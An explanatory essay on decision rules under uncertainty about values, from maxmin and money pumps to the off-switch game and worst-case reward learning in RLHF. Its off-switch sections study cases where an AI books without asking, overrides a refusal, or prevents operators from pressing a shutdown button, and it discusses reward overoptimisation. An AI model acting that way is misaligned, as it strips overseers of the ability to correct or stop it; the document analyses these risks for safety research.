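Before the assistant sees the photographs, maxmin selects the plan to follow them. Suppose they show mountains. If the assistant keeps both candidates and applies maxmin again, the lowest value is 0 for the mountains and 3 for the compromise, so it books the compromise. It would do the same after seeing photographs of a city. Either way it gets 3 on each candidate instead of the 3.75 it planned for. Decision theorists call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent makes a plan and then abandons it by applying the same rule again.

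Before the signal, the assistant averages over what the photographs might show and judges each plan by its lowest average across the candidates. After the signal, it has nothing left to average over, and although the photographs fit one candidate better than the other, it has no weights for this evidence to change. A more accurate signal doesn't help. Following a signal that was right 99% of the time would be worth 4.95 on each candidate, but the assistant would still take 3. It can learn only from evidence that rules a candidate out completely. An agent that averages over the candidates would follow the original signal if its starting weight on candidate 1 were between ⅓ and ⅔.

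One remedy is to choose a whole policy in advance and carry it out. The assistant then books the mountains when the photographs show mountains, even though the compromise now ranks higher under maxmin. To compare policies, the assistant must know beforehand which signals it might receive and how likely each is under each candidate utility function, so the policy doesn't cover evidence that nobody foresaw.

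The assistant also needs a starting point for the commitment. Taylor wants the low-impact AI to take account of everything its designers know. Otherwise it might sacrifice candidate 2 in the actual world because the same policy would have favoured candidate 2 in another world it had not yet ruled out. But the AI cannot learn about values from facts it has already taken into account. The more the designers tell it at the start, the better its guarantee fits the actual world, but the less it can learn about values. Taylor found no clear way around this.

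The assistant can instead discard candidates that the evidence makes unlikely. Photographs of mountains are three times as probable under candidate 1 as under candidate 2. With a cut-off of one half, the assistant drops any candidate under which the evidence is less than half as probable as under the best-fitting candidate, so it drops candidate 2 and books the mountains. With a cut-off of a quarter, it keeps both candidates and books the compromise. Nothing in the example determines which cut-off to use.

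Discarding a candidate also ignores how bad the agent's choice could be on that candidate. Suppose that on candidate 2 the client suffers dangerous altitude sickness, so the mountains are worth −100. Following the signal is then worth 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · (−100) = −21.25 on candidate 2. An agent that compares policies would take the compromise, but one that has dropped candidate 2 would book the mountains.

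A range of weights avoids both problems here. If the assistant starts with weights on candidate 1 from 0.4 to 0.6 and updates each of them on the photographs, the lowest rises to ⅔. The mountains are then worth at least 3.33 in the original example, so the assistant books them, and it still avoids them if they might be worth −100. But the assistant has to justify the range it chose, and in other problems ranges of weights can produce the same inconsistency.

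### When free information has negative value

An agent that maximises expected utility never has to pay to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem. If the agent can learn which of several events E has happened before it chooses an action f, then

Σ_E P(E) · max_f EU(f | E) ≥ max_f EU(f)

The left side is the expected value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Learning can't lower the expected value because the agent could still do what it would have done anyway. The theorem assumes that the information is free and changes neither the options nor the utilities. It also assumes that the agent is certain to update its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalisation, and to maximise expected utility afterwards.

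Taylor's signal has no value to an agent that reapplies maxmin, and some other information has negative value. Suppose the assistant can book the lakeside town, worth (4, 4), or the coin toss between the mountains and the city, worth (5, 5). Maxmin selects the toss. Then someone offers to reveal in advance how the coin will land. Once the assistant knows, the toss becomes a trip worth either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so maxmin selects the town. The information lowers the result by 1 on both candidates, so the assistant should accept any loss smaller than 1 on both candidates to avoid hearing it.

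The toss was a hedge between the candidates only until the agent received the information. Minimax regret has the same problem when the three trips and the toss are all available. The toss has a largest regret of 5 before the agent hears the result and 10 afterwards, while the town has 6 both times. An agent that commits to a policy avoids the loss because it can still take the toss after hearing the result.

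Expected worst case behaves like a single utility function, so Good's theorem applies to it. An agent that uses this rule books the town whether or not it knows how the coin will land. But the agent gains nothing from Taylor's signal either. Each trip has a lowest value of 0, so following the signal scores 0 however accurate it is.

Neth argues that agents that focus on bad cases may avoid information because they give extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead them. Agents with imprecise probabilities can also refuse free information.

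Agents can learn about their values from evidence about which candidate is correct, and also by describing their options in more detail. London and Mohseni (2025) study the second kind of learning in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think that one's gain is the other's loss. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can both get what they want. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining options before choosing has positive expected utility. The agent must expect the finer versions of an option to be worth, on average, what it now thinks the option is worth, and must consider it possible that they differ in value. Refinement then helps because the agent can choose the better version.

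They extend the result to agents that, like Levi's, have no single way of weighing their values. A maxmin agent can still gain nothing. If the lakeside town, which seemed to be worth (4, 4), turns out to have one version worth (6, 2) and another worth (2, 6), the worst value of each version is 2, whereas the town's was 4.

### Swaps that leave every candidate worse off

Rules that decide only when the candidates agree have a different problem. A client holds a booking worth (3.1, 1.1). A trader offers to swap it for one worth (1, 3), and then to swap that for one worth (3, 1).

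| Swap | Change on candidate 1 | Change on candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 1.1) to (1, 3) | −2.1 | +1.9 |
| (1, 3) to (3, 1) | +2 | −2 |
| Both swaps | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Maximality and V-admissibility permit each swap because it is an improvement on one candidate, but the client ends up with a booking that is worse than the original on both. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this one doesn't force the client to lose anything, because the client may also refuse either swap.

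An agent that refused every swap it didn't positively prefer would avoid the loss, but it could also miss a gain. Suppose the client starts with (3, 1) and can exchange it for (1, 3), then exchange that for (3.1, 1.1). An agent that refuses the first swap keeps (3, 1) and misses (3.1, 1.1), which is better on both candidate utility functions.

Thornley suggests that the agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up (3.1, 1.1) would therefore refuse (3, 1) and keep (1, 3). This rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

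Thornley later proposed a broader rule, Caprice, which also covers missed gains. The agent rules out any sequence of swaps if another available sequence ends at least as well on every candidate utility function and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the rest. Thornley named Caprice after a rule by Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions.

The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on its past. If it had started with (1, 3), it could have accepted (3, 1), but it may not do so after once holding (3.1, 1.1). The philosopher Johan Gustafsson holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On that view, accepting (3, 1) at the second step is never irrational, so the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson uses this conclusion to build a money pump that the agent's preferences do force it through. Thornley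 replies that the question about AI is what capable agents will do, and that such agents have good reason to take account of what they turned down.

In practice the agent may not know which offers will come. Suppose it holds (3, 1), and if it swaps to (1, 3) there is only a 50% chance that it will then be offered (3.1, 1.1). Swapping, and accepting that offer if it comes, is worth (2.05, 2.05) on average. This is worse than (3, 1) on candidate 1 and better on candidate 2, so Caprice permits keeping (3, 1). A critic objected that swapping never brings a result the agent considers worse than (3, 1) and sometimes brings a better one. But that argument relies on the principle that led to a cycle among three lotteries in Francis and Gustafsson's example.

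### How far planning protects incomplete preferences

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves when rules of this kind succeed. It builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences may be incomplete or intransitive. The agent rejects any option that it considers worse than another, and then any option it finds exactly as good as a rejected one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. If several plans are acceptable now, the agent may not follow one that it earlier considered worse than another of them.

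Whether the rule prevents dominated results depends on how the agent plans. If the agent reviews its plan at every step, the rule prevents them when the agent knows what is coming. It also prevents them under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent works backwards from its last choice, the rule doesn't need that restriction. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it never ends up with a plan it originally considered worse than another.

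Another worry is that such an agent will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it was free to choose the water. If the agent discovers options it had never considered, its past choices can restrict its later ones, but there is a limit to how much. If comparability is transitive, the options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare options within a class but not between classes. If preference is also transitive and there are no chance events, the agent still chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

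John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, objected that this moves the whole problem to the agent's initial choice of plan. Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that neither resist shutdown nor seek it. But an agent that picks a plan arbitrarily and then follows it might pick one in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. This is a serious objection to using incomplete preferences for shutdown, although it doesn't affect the proof that the agent avoids dominated results.

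### Agreements between subagents

An agent with several candidate utility functions can also resemble a committee in which each function has a subagent with a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the subagents will agree to give up some of their vetoes until the committee has complete preferences.

In one example, John and David share a pizza. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

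Suppose that on 100 evenings they get 40 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. David agrees to allow all 20 of his swaps, and John agrees to toss a coin and allow about half of his 40. They then eat anchovy about as often as before, but on about 20 evenings they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, and each gains 1 on each of those evenings.

The same method works whenever the committee prefers B to A and cannot rank a third option, C, against either. With the right probabilities, the committee gets C as often as before and sometimes gets B instead of A. If no three such options exist, Wentworth and Lorell show that a single utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that only a utility maximiser has no more agreements to make.

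The argument fits two clients better than one client with indeterminate values, since two clients can make a bargain. Even they need similar beliefs about future offers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee plans ahead when it makes the agreement but not when it trades. Thornley replies that an agent that plans ahead throughout can use Caprice and get the improvement without completing its preferences. Irreversible choices also limit the argument. If a rescue boat can save only one of two people, neither can give up a seat now in return for a better swap later.

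### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

These repairs matter for a common argument about AI. Its proponents claim that, by certain coherence theorems, any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. They say capable AI systems will avoid such strategies and so will maximise expected utility. Many also think such systems will probably seek power and resist shutdown.

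Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and others like it connect a set of axioms with a utility function and are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show how an agent can accept bets that lose for certain, but they restrict its probabilities, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments, money pumps, require further assumptions. The pump against incomplete preferences fails if the agent remembers what it turned down, and Gustafsson's pumps against violations of the other axioms assume that preferences are complete.

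A commenter on the post objected that these are still theorems about coherence in a looser sense, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Others argue that anyone who can build a capable agent with incomplete preferences could build an equally capable one with complete preferences, perhaps more simply. Thornley also concedes that an agent that can't rank two outcomes has no obvious reason to stay that way, so it might let someone give it a preference between them.

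The fungibility theorem complicates the dispute further. It implies that any unbeaten policy maximizes some weighted sum of the candidate utilities, provided the agent can mix policies. Suppose an agent takes (3, 1) over (1.1, 3.1) one day and (1, 3) over (3.1, 1.1) the next, where each pair lists an option's values under candidates 1 and 2. The first choice requires a weight on candidate 1 of at least 0.525 and the second a weight of at most 0.475, so no fixed weights fit both. If values add across days, the agent ends with (4, 4) when it could have had (4.2, 4.2). Caprice would forbid this pair of choices if the agent had planned both days together.

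An agent with incomplete preferences therefore acts more like a maximiser of one weighted sum the further ahead it plans. The weights can still be arbitrary, and they can change when the agent meets choices it didn't foresee. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales recommends using several kinds of model for advanced AI and suggests that the goals an AI will develop sometimes matter more than its formal decision procedure.

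### The off-switch game

Whether an agent values information about preferences also affects whether it will let a person stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

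Neth retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 · 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, deferring to them is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

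Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain robot might still not defer. The first is that it may not value learning, because it uses a worst-case rule or imprecise probabilities, or because it isn't certain that it will update correctly. That last doubt is reasonable, since exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general.

Whether a maxmin agent asks Alice before booking a hotel depends on the candidate set. Suppose the hotel is worth 60 on candidate 1 and −40 on candidate 2, and Alice gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. Asking is worth (59.4, −0.4), so the agent prefers to do nothing, which is safe but unhelpful. If the hotel is worth (40, 5), asking is worth (39.6, 4.95), so the agent books without asking, which is dangerous if the correct function isn't in the set.

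Neth's second reason applies even to an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose Rob now thinks that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 · 45 = 40.5 if her answers are reliable. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 + 0.1 · ε · (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is therefore better when the error rate ε exceeds about 1.2%. That isn't a high rate, because people mishear, lie and deceive themselves about what they want. The threshold falls as Rob becomes more confident, and is about 0.01% if Rob thinks the value lies between −1 and 99.

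Good's theorem still holds here, because a robot that defers not only learns the answer but also gives up the option of ignoring it. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would still expect the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to Alice after hearing her refuse, so Rob would listen and then book it anyway.

One reply is that a well-informed robot shouldn't always obey a person who makes mistakes. Neth accepts that this seems reasonable if the robot's starting probabilities are sound. But the off-switch game appealed to designers because they didn't trust themselves to specify a reward function correctly, and specifying those probabilities is presumably just as hard. A robot's mistaken confidence does limited harm when it books a hotel, but could do far more when it makes an irreversible change to the climate.

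### Deference when the person cannot compare the options

In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot also has to learn what the person wants. The person knows their own utility function and sends the robot a set of choices as a message. The robot estimates the function from these choices, then acts, does nothing or defers. If it defers, the person can make a mistake, especially when the options are close in value. Let d be the true advantage of the new action over the status quo, and let σ measure the noise in the person's judgement. In the authors' later version of the model, the person approves with probability

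Φ(d / (√2 · σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person is right half the time when d is near zero and almost always when d is large.

A robot that is certain of d never gains by deferring to such a person. If d is positive, acting is worth d, and deferring is worth d multiplied by a probability below 1. If d is negative, doing nothing is worth 0, and deferring risks a loss. A robot that is uncertain about d can gain by deferring. If d is equally likely to be 10 or −8, and the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.5 · 0.9 · 10 − 0.5 · 0.1 · 8 = 4.1, while acting is worth 1.

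Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must model its own uncertainty about the person's utility, and that a system that produces only a best estimate won't defer to someone who makes mistakes. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, however, since Rob is uncertain about the hotel and may still book it without asking.

Annotators look irrational when they are forced to choose between incomparable answers, and Benavoli and colleagues connect this problem with deference in their second 2025 paper. A robot has less reason to defer to someone who seems unreliable, so it may override a person who seems unreliable only because they have several values.

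Their remedy is to let people keep both options and to have the robot learn several utility functions. In one simulation, a person keeps two options, worth (9.1, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), but rejects a third, worth (7.25, 1.79), when the second is available. After 100 choices of this kind, the model recovers two functions that explain them, but only up to transformations that preserve each function's ranking. Maxmin and minimax regret would therefore still need a common scale from another source.

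Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a person's shutdown instruction absolute priority. Without this priority, a robot keeps working if obeying the instruction adds 50 to its utility and finishing its task adds 100. Under a lexicographic rule, the robot compares its plans first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This requires giving up the continuity axiom, because no gain on the task can make up for disobedience.

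Giving obedience priority over the task doesn't remove the need for judgement about risk. If the robot ranks plans first by their probability of obedience, a plan that raises that probability from 99.9% to 99.91% beats any improvement in the task, and the robot could spend all its time checking that the off-switch works.

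## Worst-case and regret rules in reward learning

A machine that learns what people want usually ends up with a range of reward functions that fit the evidence, and must act on that range over many steps. Computer scientists have built planners and training methods that do this with maxmin, minimax regret or expected worst case. Many of these methods take a minimum, and whether they take it before or after averaging over chance determines which dominance condition they can violate, as in the holiday example.

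### Planning with imprecise rewards

The standard model of a task with many steps is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. A policy tells the agent which action to take in each state, possibly at random. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), Regan and Boutilier study agents that know the probabilities but not the rewards. People find it hard to give an exact reward for every action in every state, so the agent starts with an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The reward functions that fit these bounds form the feasible reward set, which is the agent's candidate set.

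For a given policy, let f(s, a) be the total probability of being in state s and taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward under a reward function r is then

r · f = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Its largest regret is the highest value of r · g − r · f, where r can be any feasible reward function and g any rival policy. We can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the r and g that make it look worst. Minimax regret selects the policy that limits this damage most. If its largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any feasible reward function.

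There are infinitely many pairs of r and g, so the planner can't check them all. Instead, it uses constraint generation, which alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over a short list of pairs. The second finds the pair that gives that policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The planner stops when the new pair gives no more regret than the pairs already listed.

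Suppose a planner can choose any lottery over three options: the mountains, worth 10 under candidate 1 and 0 under candidate 2, or (10, 0); the city, worth (0, 10); and the lakeside town, worth (4, 4). It starts with the mountains. The adversary responds with candidate 2 and the city, for a regret of 10. The best choice against that pair alone is the city, so the planner switches to it, and the adversary responds with candidate 1 and the mountains, again for a regret of 10. The best choice against both pairs is a fair coin toss between the mountains and the city, with a regret of 5 on each. The adversary can't find a pair with a higher regret, so the planner stops there.

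The adversary's problem is the slow part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so exact solutions are feasible only for small tasks. Regan and Boutilier also let these variables take fractional values. This was much faster, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. Maxmin takes less computation, since their version solves only a pair of linear programs.

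The planner can also shrink the feasible set by asking questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 5?" Each question uses the midpoint of the current bounds, so either answer halves the range. One strategy always asks about the reward with the widest range. Another gives more weight to states and actions that the current policy or the adversary's rival policy visits often, because rewards elsewhere hardly affect the regret.

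Regan and Boutilier tested these strategies on 20 random tasks with ten states and five actions, so each task had 50 unknown rewards. With the second strategy, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50. The total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its original value. Asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered the regret more slowly. Finding a good policy therefore didn't require precise values for most of the rewards.

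In a larger task, the planner divided computing resources between two servers. The task had 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 state-action pairs to ask about. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. With a maxmin planner and the same questioning strategy, the questions covered 68% of the pairs.

The regret planner also had much lower true regret than the maxmin planner on the random tasks, and a better worst case except early on. Since maxmin selects the policy with the best worst case for any given feasible set, the regret planner's questions must have left it with a more useful set. Neither rule made the planner ask questions. The designers added them separately, which avoids the problem that a maxmin agent may assign no value to information.

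### Listing the policies that could be best

Another way to speed up the adversary's search is to list in advance the policies that are optimal under some feasible reward function, because its best rival policy is always one of them. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, call such policies nondominated. The term is misleading here, because the test resembles V-admissibility with all mixtures rather than maximality. The lakeside town would count as dominated, although neither of the other two trips beats it on both candidates.

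The list can be very long, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. An earlier algorithm, πWitness, looked for a reward function under which a small change to a known policy would beat every policy on the list. Each search took longer as the list grew. Oh and Kim divide the feasible reward set into regions, each with a single best policy, and cross each boundary to find the neighbouring region's policy. Their running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies on the list.

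They also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the reward set. The test tasks had 64 states, five actions and four unknown reward parameters, with about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. The approximate version came within 1% of the minimax regret in about 33 seconds, using about 840 policies. πWitness did not get that close within the 20-minute limit. These tasks are tiny compared with training a language model, where nobody could list the policies.

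### Treating a written reward function as evidence

In inverse reward design, the candidate set comes from a reward function that a designer has already written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt and forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that optimizes her function as written may drive into the lava.

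The robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a function if the behaviour it produces in training serves her true aims well:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β · expected true value of the training behaviour)

A higher β means the robot is more confident in Alice's skill as a designer. Since the training maps had no lava, a function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores or rewards it. The robot therefore has no reason to trust the value that the written function assigns to lava.

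This robot has probabilities for its candidates, so it could simply average them, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this would ignore the uncertainty they had worked to represent. Their robot samples a set of reward functions from the distribution and plans for the worst of them, in one of two ways:

- For a whole path, it adds up the rewards under each function and takes the lowest total.
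- For each step, it takes the lowest reward under any function and then adds up the results.

The second method can violate unanimity even without chance events. Suppose one path has a step worth (10, 0) followed by one worth (0, 10), and another has a step worth (4, 4) followed by one worth (0, 0). The first path totals (10, 10) and the second (4, 4). But the lowest rewards at each step add up to 0 for the first path and 4 for the second, so the robot takes the path that both functions rank lower. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the method, still lists both ways of taking the worst case.

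In a preliminary comparison, however, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the robot has only a sample of reward functions. The whole-path version needs one sampled function that assigns low rewards to every kind of terrain, while the step-by-step version can use a different function for each kind. Its extra caution may therefore make up for a poor sample.

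The robot also needs a zero point for each function. The team tried giving 0 to the starting position, which makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain, much like the AI in Taylor's low-impact proposal. Giving 0 to the average behaviour in training worked best, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps.

The main experiment used test maps that were 5% lava. The cautious robot drove onto lava less often than a robot that took the written function literally, even when it had only 50 numerical features of the terrain and no direct indicator for lava. Both did worse when Alice's function relied on a classifier trained only on the three safe kinds of terrain. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a pot of gold, so "Inverse Reward Design" calls for later versions that ask the designer follow-up questions.

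### The lowest score from several reward models

Developers who train language models on human feedback face a related problem. As training continues, the language model's score on the reward model (a reward function fitted to people's choices) keeps rising, but the quality people care about may eventually fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models would help. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters played the part of human judgement and labelled pairs of responses. The team then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They combined the five scores for each response in three ways:

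- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a constant λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

They first used the scores for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, all three methods ended with higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not.

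They also trained the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Used alone, the lowest score and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimisation. Either one eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving far from its starting point. With a single reward model, the team needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance.

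Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one of the five models doesn't overrate the response. But the models learned from the same labels, so they can all overrate the same response. They also estimate a single gold standard rather than represent rival views of what is valuable, so this is good evidence about handling errors but weak evidence about how to treat people who disagree.

The two uses also differ in how they treat dominance. Best-of-n sampling chooses among finished responses, so no lottery is involved. If every reward model scores one response higher than another, the first response's lowest score is also higher. PPO trains a policy that produces different responses with different probabilities. It takes the lowest score for each response and then averages over responses, which is the expected worst-case rule.

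The variance penalty can select a response that every reward model scores lower than an alternative. Suppose two reward models give one response (10, 1) and another (0, 0). With λ at 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-n sampling, the first response gets 5.5 − 0.5 · 20.25 = −4.625 and the second gets 0, so the method selects the second even though both models score the first higher. With two reward models and this λ, raising the higher score lowers the total when the gap between the scores already exceeds 2. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far apart the scores usually are.

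*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects that ensembles need extra memory and computation, and looks for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. Coste and colleagues had argued that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes far fewer resources than pretraining a larger one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still uses both cautious rules to combine ensemble scores.

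### Groups with different preferences

When reward models represent different groups of people, their disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than error. Ordinary training on human feedback fits one reward model to everyone's choices, which in effect averages the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how badly the resulting language model serves a group. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

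Their method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains a single language model by finding the group with the lowest expected reward, adjusting the model in that group's favour, and checking again which group is worst off. The objective is

max over policies π of [ minᵤ E_π(rᵤ) − β · KL ],

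where rᵤ is the reward model for group u and KL measures the distance from the starting model. The expectation comes before the minimum, so apart from the penalty this is maxmin.

The largest experiments used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

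| Training method | Win rate for group A (majority) | Win rate for group B (minority) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The win rates are against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge. The test had only 50 prompts, so a gap of two points is one prompt. The minority's gain over the ten-to-one model is much larger, and the same pattern appeared on two other pairs of groups.

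The objective averages over prompts as well as responses, so a language model could score well by fully satisfying one group on half the prompts and the other group on the rest. This is easier to defend if both groups use the model for similar things. People who mostly ask about topics on which the model favors the other group would benefit little.

Maxmin also needs a common zero point for the groups' scores, which the usual training data do not provide. These reward models learn from choices between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores would not change how well they fit the data. But it could change which group the training helps.

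A more practical weakness is that a small group supplies little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the two groups fared similarly under MaxMin-RLHF only once the minority's share reached about 20%. They keep the maxmin objective but learn shared features from everyone's data, and then learn how much each group cares about each feature. They also subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

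In a test on film reviews, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also short. With a minority share of 1%, the new method gave the minority an average score of 0.687, against 0.590 for MaxMin-RLHF and 0.808 for a policy trained on the true rewards. In a test on school mathematics problems, the minority wanted longer explanations. The new method scored much higher at a share of 5% (0.288 against 0.137), but MaxMin-RLHF scored higher at 15% (0.317 against 0.277) and at 20%. Sharing data therefore seems to help most when the minority is very small.

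Some methods from 2026 protect smaller groups without a worst-case rule. *MixDPO* (2026) addresses the problem that common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. It treats preference strength as variable and reports better results for subgroups, with competitive results overall. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare a response with the past rewards of its own preference group instead of the current batch. This sets a separate baseline for each group, much as the statistical methods do for moral theories. Training converged faster and reached higher rewards than with the standard version of the algorithm. *MINT* (2026), by contrast, uses min-selection to balance several objectives.

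The evidence for worst-case training is therefore promising but narrow. The ensemble, MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF experiments used language models with at most 7 billion parameters, and usually used other models or simple formulas in place of people. They are weak evidence about how much the same rules would help the much larger models people use now.

### Softening the minimum

Strict maxmin gives no credit for improving anything except the lowest value. Soft maximin gives most of the weight to low values but some to the others. One version passes each value v through a function that falls steeply below zero and flattens above it, and then adds up the results:

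s(v) = ln(v + 1) if v is above 0, and 1 − exp(−v) otherwise

A fall from 0 to −3 subtracts about 19, while a rise from 0 to 3 adds only about 1.4. If the exponential formula also applied above zero, no gain there could add more than 1, and the agent would have little reason to pursue large gains. The logarithm keeps rising, so the agent will accept a small loss on one candidate for a large enough gain on another. Like maxmin, the rule needs a common scale, because it treats zero as a special point for every candidate.

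Softening the minimum doesn't remove the conflict between caution and dominance, because the ranking still depends on whether the agent averages before or after applying the function. If it applies the function to expected values, the toss between the mountains and the city scores 2 · ln 6, or about 3.58, and the lakeside town scores 2 · ln 5, or about 3.22. If it applies the function to each outcome and then averages, the toss scores only 2.40, which is below the town's score.

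| Method | When it applies the cautious step | Town (4, 4) or toss | Condition it can violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin and minimax regret planning (Regan and Boutilier) | After averaging over chance | Toss | Outcome dominance |
| Inverse reward design, whole path (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | On the total for one path | No toss on offer | Neither, if paths are certain |
| Inverse reward design, step by step | On each step, before adding | No toss on offer | Unanimity |
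| Lowest ensemble score with PPO (Coste and colleagues) | On each response, before averaging | Town | Unanimity |
| Variance penalty with PPO, λ = 0.5 | On each response, before averaging | Town | Unanimity |
| MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) and SharedRep-RLHF (Mukherjee and colleagues) | After averaging over prompts and responses | Toss | Outcome dominance |
| Soft maximin on expected values | After averaging over chance | Toss | Outcome dominance |
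| Soft maximin on each outcome | Before averaging over chance | Town | Unanimity |

The table leaves out the KL and uncertainty penalties, which can change a comparison.

### Testing a trained system for violations

These experiments mainly measure regret, contact with lava, gold scores and win rates. None of these measures compares a compromise with a lottery between two extremes, so they would not reveal a violation of unanimity or outcome dominance. The objective functions allow such violations, but the results don't show how often they occur in trained systems.

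A practitioner could find out how often the conflict arises by scoring many responses to the same prompt with two reward models and looking for sets of three that resemble the holiday trips. In such a set, X scores high on the first model and low on the second, and Y does the reverse. Z has a better lowest score than either, but each model scores Z below the average of its scores for X and Y.

The next step is to calculate the training objective for two policies, one that always gives Z and another, C, that tosses a fair coin between X and Y. If the objective ranks Z above C, it violates unanimity, because both reward models give C the higher average. If it ranks C above Z even though it ranks Z above both X and Y, it violates outcome dominance. For minimax regret, all four options must be available in every comparison.

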